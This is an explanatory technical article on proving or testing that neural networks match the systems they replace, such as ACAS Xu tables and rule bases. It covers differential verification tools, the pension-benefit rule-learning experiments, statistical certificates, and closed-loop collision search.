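- **Lookup table:** one constraint for each cell, "if *x* lies in this cell, the output is the stored value". A table with hundreds of millions of cells is too large to encode in one piece, which is one reason to work through it box by box, as Damour and colleagues did.

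Trees, rules and tables have outputs that jump, which makes a tolerance harder to meet. Suppose a rule sets a heater's power to 1 below 18 degrees and to 0 from 18 degrees upwards. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, and its value at 18 degrees must be at least 0.5 away from 0 or from 1. The rule gives both of those outputs very close to 18 degrees, so no ReLU network can meet a tolerance below 0.5. Comparing on/off decisions instead helps only if the network switches at exactly 18 degrees. Engineers have to leave a narrow strip around each threshold out of *X*, or accept either output there.

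The formulas also describe exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every intermediate result. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to compare a small part of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with a symbolic program. Its proofs cover the exact version of that part, not the rounded calculation the machine runs, so the method also tests the running code directly. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note that no available tool for comparing two networks offers a principled argument about rounding. A result that barely meets its tolerance in exact arithmetic may therefore exceed it on the device.

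### How hard the problem is

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proves that finding a violation of the tolerance condition for two ReLU networks is NP-complete. For such problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly. Proving that no violation exists is therefore coNP-complete. In that paper, Teuber and colleagues also prove the same for the condition that both networks pick the same top option.

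The proof for the tolerance condition starts from the problem of deciding whether a single network *N* has an input whose output meets a given condition, which Katz and colleagues had already shown to be NP-complete. The proof then builds a second network from *N* that also contains that output condition, so that the two networks differ by ε or more exactly when *N* has such an input. A fast method for comparing any two networks would therefore also solve the older problem fast.

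These results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains the difficulty. Once a solver has fixed whether each ReLU unit's input is positive or negative, the whole network is a single linear function and the check is easy. But two networks of 300 ReLU units each, the size of the public ACAS Xu networks, have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of signs between them.

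Most tools therefore use *branch and bound*. They first calculate a range for each unit's input. If a range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one case remains for that unit. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into its two cases and calculates new ranges for each. The tree of cases can still grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) points out, so these tools depend on tight ranges to close branches early.

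### Tracking the difference between two networks

Calculating an output range for each network and then subtracting the ranges gives very loose bounds on their difference. For example, if *f(x)* = ReLU(*x*) and *g(x)* = ReLU(1.01*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, then the output of *f* lies in [0, 1] and that of *g* in [0, 1.01]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−1.01, 1] for *f* − *g*. To reach those endpoints, *f* would have to be 0 while *g* is 1.01, or *f* would have to be 1 while *g* is 0. Both combinations are impossible because the two functions receive the same *x*.

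A program that tracks the difference starts with the difference between the two units' inputs, *x* − 1.01*x* = −0.01*x*, which lies in [−0.01, 0.01]. ReLU never increases the gap between two numbers, so the difference between the outputs also lies in [−0.01, 0.01], an interval about a hundredth as wide as the other bound. Splitting the input range at *x* = 0 gives the true range, [−0.01, 0], because both outputs are 0 when *x* is negative and the difference is exactly −0.01*x* when *x* is positive.

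The program can also prove a small tolerance using separate ranges, but only with many more splits. For a tolerance of 0.05, it would have to cut the interval from −1 to 1 into 23 pieces, and the number of pieces multiplies with each additional input.

In a network with many layers, the program updates the difference at each one. Let *u* and *v* be the values that enter a layer in *f* and in *g*, with weights *W₁* and *W₂* and biases *b₁* and *b₂*. Then

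(*W₁u* + *b₁*) − (*W₂v* + *b₂*) = *W₁*(*u* − *v*) + (*W₁* − *W₂*)*v* + (*b₁* − *b₂*).

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two come from differences between the two networks' weights and biases in this layer. If the networks are nearly the same, all three terms are small.

The advantage of tracking the difference directly is clearest when the two networks are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with two hidden units that computes ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) for inputs between 0 and 1. The paper's approximation bounds the output by [0, 3], although the output never exceeds 2. Subtracting the ranges of two identical copies gives [−3, 3], but every term in the layer formula is 0, so the tracked difference is exactly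 0. A general solver has no such shortcut. Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of identical networks as a sanity check, and it gave the right verdict but took longer on the larger networks.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced the method in 2020 with ReluDiff, which propagates upper and lower bounds on the difference through both networks together. Later that year, Paulsen, Wang and colleagues introduced NeuroDiff, which approximates the differences more finely. Both tools can prove that the networks' outputs agree within a tolerance, but not that the networks choose the same top option.

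VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, replaces these bounds with *zonotopes*. It writes each unit's value as a linear expression in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. For example, the expression 0.5 + 0.3*e₁* − 0.1*e₂* ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Both networks' expressions use the same input variables, so VeryDiff can track which values occur together. If a ReLU unit's input may have either sign, VeryDiff approximates the unit's output by a straight line and adds a new variable for the error. A third set of expressions describes the difference between paired units in the two networks. Each unit in a pair can be always positive, always negative or undecided. VeryDiff has an exact expression for the difference in six of the nine possible combinations.

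The paired layers must have the same number of units. If engineers have *pruned* a network (removed some of its units), a tool can replace the missing units with ones that always output 0. Li, Song and Li (2026) present this in *SimCert* as an advance on earlier tools that track differences, but Teuber and colleagues had already checked pruned networks.

Tracking the difference also requires the two networks to have similar weights. Teuber and colleagues found that the speed-up shrinks as the weights move apart and as the networks get deeper. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can make *W₁* − *W₂* large and the bounds useless. A student network trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs will also usually have weights unrelated to the teacher's. If the original is a table or a rule base, it has no weights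 to subtract. The fastest method therefore suits replacements made by modifying the original network, and other replacements need slower, general solvers.

### What current tools can prove

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on one core of a desktop processor. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, which they ran on joined networks. The original networks recognised handwritten digits, gave ACAS Xu advisories or classified particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where networks must be very small to keep up with the data.

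| | ACAS Xu | Digits | Particle jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU units in the original | 300 | 200 | 40 to 160 |
| Units removed | 5–30% | 5% | 10–50%, then retrained |
| Condition | scores within 0.05 | scores within 1.0 | same class where the original is confident |
| Time limit per case | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cases | 306 | 701 | 1,600 |
| Proofs by VeryDiff | 150 | 352 | 77 |
| Proofs by α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 | 18 |
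| Counterexamples by VeryDiff | 153 | 62 | 1,427 |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu cases, and it was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the cases where both tools succeeded. It settled 59 per cent of the digit cases. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples in the digit cases than VeryDiff did (110 against 62), probably because it attacks the network directly before attempting a proof.

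Tracking the difference mattered much more for the digits than for ACAS Xu. When Teuber and colleagues switched it off, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 for the digits but only from 150 to 149 for ACAS Xu. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a program can make up for loose bounds by cutting the region into small pieces. An image has 784 pixels, which is too many for that to work. Even with tracking, the regions for the digits are tiny. Each one surrounds a single image and lets every pixel vary by 3 to 6 brightness levels, or lets 15 to 24 chosen pixels vary freely.

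With a tolerance of 1.0 on the scores, the two networks are certain to recognise the same digit only where the original's top score exceeds its next highest by more than 2.0. Classifiers usually turn their scores *zᵢ* into confidences that add up to 1, using the *softmax* formula e^*zᵢ* / Σ e^*zⱼ*. Teuber and colleagues show that if an option has a confidence of at least δ, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). A lead of 2.0 corresponds to δ = 0.88, so a proof for a tolerance of 1.0 guarantees the same digit only where the original is more than 88 per cent confident.

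Proving that two networks make the same choice on every input is harder, and tracking the difference between them doesn't help. Suppose we know that the original network scores option A highest, perhaps by a minute amount, and that the two networks' leads for A differ by at most 0.3. This shows only that the replacement's lead for A is above −0.3, so the replacement may choose another option. On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff produced fewer proofs of agreement with tracking (1,401) than without it (1,433), because the extra calculation used up time.

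If the original leads by at least 2.2, the same bound of 0.3 leaves the replacement with a lead of at least 1.9. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, *δ-Top-1 equivalence*, which requires the replacement to make the same choice only where the original's confidence is at least δ. This is the condition in the particle-jet column. A δ of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2.

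The weaker condition made it possible to prove agreement over much larger regions than a neighbourhood of one image. In one case, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove the condition at 90 per cent for a network with two layers of 20 units. Without tracking, the tool had covered only 19 per cent of the input space after 10 minutes. But only 77 of the 1,600 cases produced a proof, and some of those proofs guarantee almost nothing because they hold only for confidences above 99.99999 per cent. The many counterexamples reflect real changes in behaviour, since pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75 per cent to below 50.

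The condition also depends on the original system producing a meaningful confidence value. A table of scores might provide one, but most rule bases do not. If the original's confidence is rarely high, even a poor replacement can meet the condition.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a newer branch-and-bound method that pairs up units and splits on the sign of the difference between them, rather than on the sign of a single unit. If *d* is the difference before ReLU, the difference afterwards lies in [0, *d*] when *d* is positive and in [*d*, 0] when *d* is negative, so both ranges are tighter than before the split.

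The tool SABRE compares one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, not two networks' outputs on the same input. It was tested on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 units and time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. RaVeN, an existing tool that doesn't split, solved 115 problems, and SABRE solved another 204, bringing the total to 39 per cent. Two versions that split on single units added only 93 and 98.

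| Benchmark | Units | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

On the photographs, splitting on single units worked better, adding 28 and 31 solutions against SABRE's 23. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the problems with the smallest distance between the two inputs, where differences are already small and splitting them gains little. The method may also gain little on a lightly modified copy of a network, where the differences would be small too. The splitting rule doesn't require the paired units to belong to the same network, but the experiments didn't include pairs of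 different networks.

### Certificates for most inputs

A single counterexample, however rare, makes a proof over all inputs impossible. Li and colleagues object that this treats very different replacements alike, since a compressed network that might exceed the tolerance on 0.5 per cent of inputs would fail just as one that exceeds it on 10 per cent would. Their tool SimCert instead certifies that the tolerance holds on at least a share γ of the input region, measured by volume.

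SimCert first tracks the difference through both networks and encloses it between two linear functions of the input. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, from probability theory, to put an upper limit on how often those functions can leave the tolerance. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values, whereas Bernstein's also uses the variance. A compressed network usually deviates from its original by similar amounts across the region, so the variance is small and the guarantee is stronger.

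In their example, *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09*x* − 0.45 and 0.03*x* + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within 0.5 for at least 13.9 per cent of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6 per cent. With a single input variable, one can also calculate the share directly. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line stays above −0.5 whenever *x* is above −0.556, so at least 77.8 per cent of inputs are within the tolerance. Even Bernstein's inequality therefore establishes only a small part of the agreement that the two lines prove. The inequalities are still useful because direct calculation becomes difficult with hundreds of input variables.

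A certificate with γ = 0.999 guarantees that inputs outside the tolerance fill at most a thousandth of the region. γ is a share of inputs, not the probability that the certificate is correct, although Li and colleagues call it a confidence level. The certificate does not identify the exceptions or limit how large the error is on them. It guarantees that violations will be rare in use only if real inputs are spread across the region as the calculation assumes. An aircraft system's exceptions could cluster in the encounters where the advisory matters most, just as the heater network's errors cluster near its threshold.

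### Two implementations of one language model

The networks in these tests have fewer than 10,000 units. Language models have billions of parameters, and at that size the available proofs cover only whether two programs run the *same* model correctly. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of models in Transformers, a widely used library of reference implementations, with versions in vLLM, which engineers have optimised for speed. The Transformers version is the original here, and both versions load the same weights.

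Their tool, Emerge, represents each program as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications. It then sorts the results of these operations into groups that it has established to be equal:

1. It matches the inputs and weights. In the language model GPT-2, for example, it finds that one program stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped.
2. Wherever both programs apply the same operation to equal values, it marks the results as equal.
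3. Where the operations differ, it compares the values they produce in an actual run. If these match within a small tolerance, it proposes a general rule, such as that one library's "linear" operation equals another's "addmm" with the matrix swapped.
4. It checks the rule with a solver where it can and with random tests where it can't, then applies the rule throughout the graph.
5. If the final outputs end up in the same group, it declares the programs equivalent.

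This works at a scale where the earlier methods fail because the tool doesn't need to analyse what the model has learned. A rule about swapping a matrix holds for any numbers in the matrix, so the tool doesn't have to split ReLU units into cases or bound the output. The amount of work depends on the number of operations in the graph, not the number of parameters, and the tool can reuse a rule it finds in one layer in all similar layers.

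*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) uses the same kind of grouping to compare a model on one device with a version that splits its matrices across several devices. It relies on rules people wrote in advance, whereas Emerge finds its own.

Emerge's result is not a complete proof, because it relies on random tests for custom operations whose inner workings the solver cannot analyze. Fast programs often use such operations to combine several steps, as in GPT-2's attention step, a central part of the model. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers confirmed, so it is still useful for finding mistakes.

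For small parts of a transformer, solvers can compare the learned behaviour directly with a written program. When a part is too complicated to encode, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* builds a simpler stand-in, confirms that it matches the original part on every input in a finite list, and then compares the program with the stand-in. The result applies to the real network only for inputs on that list.

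Two separately trained language models have no matching weights, no natural pairing between their intermediate results, and no algebraic rule that turns one into the other, so a proof would have to reason about the numbers in both models over every possible text. The attempt would almost certainly turn up a counterexample. Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that even a pruned copy of a small network makes the same choices as the original over large regions of inputs, because pruning always changes some behaviour. Separately trained models will differ far more, and if one is chosen because it is better, some of those differences are the reason for using it.

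## Does high test accuracy show that a network has learned the old rules?

When engineers cannot prove that a network matches the original system, they usually test it on cases kept out of its training and count how often the two agree. If the original is a set of rules, a score of 99 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems that the network has learned them. An experiment with an invented welfare benefit showed this in 1993.

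### The pension-benefit experiment

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six rules:

- **Age:** the claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- **Contributions:** the claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
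- **Spouse:** the claimant is married to the patient.
- **Residence:** the claimant is not absent from the UK.
- **Capital:** the claimant has no more than £3,000.
- **Distance:** the hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, and further away if the patient is an out-patient.

He used a fictional benefit because he could only judge what the networks had learned if he knew the rules himself.

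The rules depend on 12 inputs. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones, and a program generated 2,400 training cases. Half the claimants qualified. The rest were in six equal groups, one for each rule. The program made every claimant in a group break that group's rule and filled in the other details at random, so most rejected claimants broke several rules. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). On 2,000 new cases from the same program, they were right 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of the time.

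He then took claimants who met every rule except possibly the age rule, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted them at any age. The three-layer network, which had the lowest test score, did respond to age, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. Varying the distance in the same way made no difference to the output of any of the three networks.

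### How four rules can score 99 per cent

A network can do without two rules because the other four already exclude nearly all the same people. Bench-Capon's calculation starts from 1,200 rejected claimants, 200 for each rule, and assumes that each of them has an even chance of breaking any other rule. A network that knows only the spouse rule catches the 200 claimants who were meant to break it and half of the other 1,000. In general, a network that knows *k* of the six rules wrongly accepts

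200 × (6 − *k*) × (1/2)^*k*

claimants. For *k* = 4 that is 25. The network also accepts all 1,200 claimants who qualify, so it is right in 2,375 of 2,400 cases, or about 98.95 per cent. That is very close to what the real networks scored.

Assuming an even chance of meeting each rule understates the problem. Only six of the 32 possible contribution records satisfy the contributions rule. With the input ranges used in a later replication, a randomly generated claimant meets the contributions, spouse, residence and capital rules together only 1.4 per cent of the time. A network that had learned those four rules perfectly and the other two not at all would then score 99.8 per cent. A test set of 2,000 cases would include, on average, about one person who fails on age alone and one who fails on distance alone.

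Bench-Capon therefore built a test set of *single-failure cases*, in which every rejected claimant breaks exactly one rule. The networks' accuracy fell to 72.25, 76.67 and 74.33 per cent. If half of these claimants qualified, as in his other data, a network that had fully learned only four rules would have scored 83.3 per cent. The networks scored lower, so they had not fully learned the remaining four rules either.

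### The replication and the repair

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They also built test sets in which only the age rule or only the distance rule decides the outcome. These are the results for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age rule | Distance rule |
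|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A program that accepted everyone would score 50 per cent on the distance rule, so the networks in the top row had learned essentially nothing about it. The deeper networks did no better, scoring 50 to 53 per cent on the two rules.

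More data helped, but the choice of cases mattered more. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases did better on both rules than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary test also ranks the networks in the wrong order. An engineer who compared the top two rows by their ordinary scores would pick the network that has not learned two of the rules.

Bench-Capon had already tried this repair in 1993. Retraining his one-layer network on single-failure cases changed its behaviour a great deal but left its score on the ordinary test at 99.25 per cent. The retrained network accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50, so the gap between the sexes was right but both ages were 15 years too low. Steging and colleagues used 50,000 single-failure cases and got networks that switched at the correct ages, 60 for women and 65 for men.

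Networks of this size can learn both rules. Steging and colleagues also tested networks on a benefit that had only the age and distance rules and no irrelevant inputs. Two-layer networks trained on ordinary cases scored 99.9 per cent on age and 98.1 per cent on distance. Removing the irrelevant inputs may have helped, but the main change was that the networks could no longer rely on other rules to predict the outcome.

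Networks trained on a real law gave a similar result. Dutch tort law determines whether someone who caused damage has to repair it. Steging and colleagues wrote it as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which allow only 1,024 cases. Networks with one or two hidden layers learned the law perfectly when trained on all of them, although Steging and colleagues remark that a lookup table would then do just as well. With 500 training cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the possibilities, the networks still scored 98 to 99 per cent on an ordinary test.

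One of the five conditions is imputability, roughly whether the act can be put down to the person. In 128 of the 1,024 cases, this condition alone decides whether there is a duty to repair, and in 16 of those the right answer is that there is none. Steging and colleagues report that the three-layer networks wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5 per cent of such cases. Their accuracy figures for the same 128 cases, 91 to 94 per cent, imply errors in only about half to three-quarters of the 16. Either way, the networks had learned little of the condition, and this would hardly show in the ordinary accuracy score, because getting all 16 wrong lowers accuracy over the full 1,024 cases by only 1.6 percentage points.

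### Testing one rule at a time

Steging and colleagues turn this into a general method. Testers confirm that the network's ordinary accuracy is acceptable, use their knowledge of the domain to build a test set for each rule, and then score the network on each set separately. An old rule base makes this easy, because engineers can see from the rules which facts to vary and can run the old system to label as many cases as they like. Someone who has only past decisions can do neither. Bench-Capon thought that many real claims might fail only one condition, since people who fail most of the conditions seldom apply, but he did not regard this as settled.

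Looking inside the network is a poor way to check whether it has learned the rules. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, to predict the inputs from the outcome, and ranked the inputs by how strongly they responded. Two irrelevant inputs ranked above sex, which does matter. Distance and type of patient did not appear at all, because each matters only in combination with the other.

Software testers have a similar criterion, *modified condition/decision coverage*. As *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) explains, it requires tests to show that each condition in a program independently affects the outcome. In its strict form, this takes at least *N* + 1 tests for *N* conditions, so seven could be enough for the pension benefit, rather than 64 to cover every combination of met and unmet rules. Aviation and car-industry standards use the criterion,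 according to *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024). But seven tests would be far too few for a network, which may treat a woman of 60 correctly and a woman of 75 wrongly, whereas a program that contains the line "age is at least 60" treats everyone aged 60 or over alike. Testers need many cases for each rule, especially close to its threshold.

A test can also separate the rules by grading the model's reasons as well as its decision. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which a rule base labels generated cases and a language model has to say whether an applicant is admitted and which requirements are missing. The answer counts as right only if it names every missing requirement. With this grading, a claimant who breaks both the spouse rule and the distance rule would expose a model that knows only one of them, which grading only the decision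 on that case could not do. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision, so cases that break only one rule are still the more direct test.

Such tests are also possible when the original is something other than a rule base, such as a map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models trained on routes through Manhattan. Every next turn they predicted was legal, so they all passed the usual test perfectly. But an earlier study had found that the street maps implied by such models were incoherent, with streets in impossible orientations. Researchers could tell because they had the true map, and they used it to build harder tests, such as checking whether a model predicts the same continuations for two routes that end at the same intersection.

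When single-failure cases are rare in the available data, engineers can sometimes construct them. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) does this for rules about images. It takes the evidence for one part of a rule from one picture and the evidence for the other part from a different picture, and calculates the correct label from the rule's logic. The network can then no longer rely on the two conditions occurring together.

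A network can sometimes learn the part of a rule that its training cases leave out. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers trained to predict a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The researchers withheld one entry of the rule's table from all direct training. Methods that guess from similar examples must get that entry wrong, but some of the transformers got it right every time, and the researchers found the exact rule in the weights. They had to test the missing entry to learn this, because accuracy on the other entries could not show it.

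### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose a network disagrees with its original on a share *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p*, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 random cases without a disagreement, the limit is 0.03 per cent. At that rate, the network would get 36,000 of the 120 million entries in the 2018 aircraft table wrong. Bringing the limit below one wrong entry would take about 360 million random cases, three times as many as checking every entry once.

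The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. Only about one in 370 benefit claimants drawn evenly from the replication's input ranges would qualify, so a network that rejected everybody would agree with the rules 99.7 per cent of the time. The same network would score 50 per cent on Bench-Capon's test cases, where half the claimants qualify. The aircraft networks' overall agreement also depended on the mix of states.

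*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) shows how narrow such a limit can be. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 gave no right answers in 70 attempts at eligibility questions with nested exceptions. The formula puts its success rate at no more than 4.19 per cent. But the 70 attempts were ten runs on each of seven questions, chosen because the model had already failed them. The limit therefore applies only to those seven questions, and it did not hold for long. A month later, the model available under the same name answered most of them correctly.

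An engineer who has the original system can draw a separate sample for each rule. If the network makes no errors on 3,000 claimants who break only the distance rule, its error rate for such claimants is at most about 0.1 per cent. Testing all six rules this way takes 18,000 cases. A sample from Bench-Capon's ordinary mix would need more than 6 million cases to include 3,000 people who fail on distance alone.

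### Language models and known rules

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* They wrote pairs of cases that differ in one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and only one of the two requests is late. Before training on such pairs, their model chose the right action in 55 per cent of cases but got both cases right in only 30 per cent of pairs. After training, it got both right in 98.7 per cent of pairs.

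The rules in these pairs came from templates. Training brought no clear gain on insurance, policy and contract questions written by people. On the shorter texts, the model chose correctly in 18 of 36 cases both before and after training. Rajput and colleagues also point out that they changed the facts but never the rule, so the model may have learned a pattern of answers without using the rule. This is a serious gap for a model that has to apply whatever policy it is given. It matters less when a network replaces a single fixed rule base, because the network only has to apply those rules correctly.

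Wrong answers can also show which part of a rule a network has missed. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test for a language model trained on a made-up rule of arithmetic, which adds 18 to the sum of two numbers if the first is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. Adding 9 where it should add 18 suggests that the model has learned both amounts but not when to use each. Adding nothing suggests that it has fallen back on ordinary addition. A model that has learned "larger than" instead of "at least as large as" fails only when the two numbers are equal, a case that a random test would seldom include.

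Giving a model the rules does not guarantee that it applies them. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions on taxes, airline baggage, housing and immigration, each with a reference program that works out the answer from the rules. On the hardest tax calculations, the best of the 2025 models tested was right 44.4 per cent of the time. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the tax law with software tools instead of reading it all at once. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on those calculations from 30 to 60 per cent but lowered that of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 34 to 11 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, and comparing their answers with those of the reference programs would show by how much and on which rules.

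### Building the rules into the network

Engineers can design the network so that it cannot leave out a rule, instead of testing whether training has missed one. *Generating adaptation rule-specific neural networks*, by Bureš, Hnětynka and colleagues, starts from rules such as one that controls access to a factory workplace. A worker may enter between 20 minutes before the shift and 20 minutes after it, if they are at the right gate and have picked up protective headgear.

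Each condition becomes a small network whose output lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true), or stays an ordinary piece of code that returns 0 or 1. An "and" that joins *k* conditions with outputs *t₁* to *tₖ* becomes

*S*(*p* × (*t₁* + … + *tₖ* − *k* + 0.5)), where *S(z)* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

The function *S* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant *p* sets how strict the "and" is. With three conditions and *p* = 10, the result is *S*(5), or 0.993, if all three are true, and *S*(−5), or 0.007, if one is false. Training can adjust the conditions within limits set by the designer, but it cannot change this formula, so a single failed condition always keeps the worker out.

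Bureš and colleagues used the original rule to label about 500,000 cases in each of two data sets. They spread the rejected cases evenly over every combination of failed conditions, so cases that failed only one condition were common. One set contained only randomly generated cases. In the other, the accepted cases came from a simulated factory.

| Network | Trainable weights | Accuracy, random cases | Accuracy, partly simulated cases |
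|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68,353 | 99.159% | 99.393% |
| Time condition learned as two thresholds | 2 | 98.878% | 92.867% |
| Time condition learned as flexible intervals | 21 | 99.999% | 99.993% |
| All three conditions learned | 1,227 | 99.978% | 99.575% |

The network with 21 weights made far fewer errors than the ordinary one with 68,353. The version with two weights did worse, even though the original time condition has only two thresholds. Presumably it had enough weights to express the rule, but training failed to put the thresholds in the right places. So even a network with the right structure needs testing.

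The evidence for the method comes from only two applications. One used real data from a university system that assigns students' programming exercises to servers. Accuracy was only about 85 per cent, which Bureš and colleagues attribute to noise in the data. The method also requires engineers to rewrite each condition by hand in a form that a network can learn, and it works only if the original system consists of explicit conditions, which excludes lookup tables.

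Researchers have built networks from rules for decades. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes an early system, KBANN, which turned existing rules into a network, refined it through training and then extracted updated rules that only approximated what the network did. In the paper's newer design, the network is a logical formula if all its units meet a certain condition. Engineers could then compare the old rules with the learned ones as formulas, without sampling.

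If the rules do not need to change, it may be simpler to keep using them and add a network only for what they cannot do. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) have a language model extract the facts from a customer's question, such as the weight of each bag. A logic solver then applies the airline's rules to those facts. Three of the four models tested got 94 to 100 per cent of baggage fees right, and the smallest got 61 per cent. With the written policy in the prompt and no solver, none got more than 38 per cent. The logic must also be correct. In this study, another language model wrote it from the policy and left some known gaps. On income tax, the combination reached only 31 per cent. On questions about conduct at work, where the rules are simple but the facts are hard to judge, the solver brought no consistent advantage.

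## Does agreement on single decisions keep the whole system safe?

ACAS Xu issues an advisory about once a second, so an encounter can take 60 decisions or more. Suppose a network gives the wrong advisory once in every 1,000 decisions and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 60 decisions is then 1 − 0.999^60, or 5.8 per cent. A network that agrees with the original system 99.9 per cent of the time would therefore give a wrong advisory in about one in 17 such encounters.

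Real errors cluster at the boundaries between advisories, so they are not independent. An encounter that calls for a turn crosses such a boundary at least twice, when the turn begins and when it ends. If errors came in runs of ten, about 6 encounters in 1,000 would contain any, compared with 58 if errors were independent, but in each of those 6 the drone would receive wrong advice for ten seconds.

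Each decision affects the next one. An advisory changes the drone's path, and the path determines which inputs the system receives a second later. Engineers call this combination of decisions and physical process a *closed loop*. In ACAS Xu the previous advisory is an input, so one wrong advisory also changes which of the 45 networks runs next. A replacement can therefore bring the drone into situations that never arise with the original system. But many errors are harmless, such as a turn that starts one second late while the intruder is miles away.

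Engineers therefore cannot work out a collision rate from an agreement rate unless the two systems give the same output for every input. In that case, both fly the same path, so the replacement is exactly as safe as the original.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran searched for collisions in the closed loop formed by the early public ACAS Xu networks and a simple model of two aircraft. Their assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They counted a collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally without safe vertical separation. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the networks' range.

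The search runs backwards in time:

1. It divides all collision states into small cells, initially 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. With five possible previous advisories and two cases for vertical movement, this makes 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates exactly which states lead there from one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
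3. It rounds those earlier states, runs the networks on them and keeps only the states where a network really does issue that advisory.
4. It repeats the process from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search gets back to a distance beyond 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.

Because of the rounding, such a collision might not happen with the real networks, so Bak and Tran replayed each one without rounding. If the collision did not happen again, they made the cells smaller and repeated the search.

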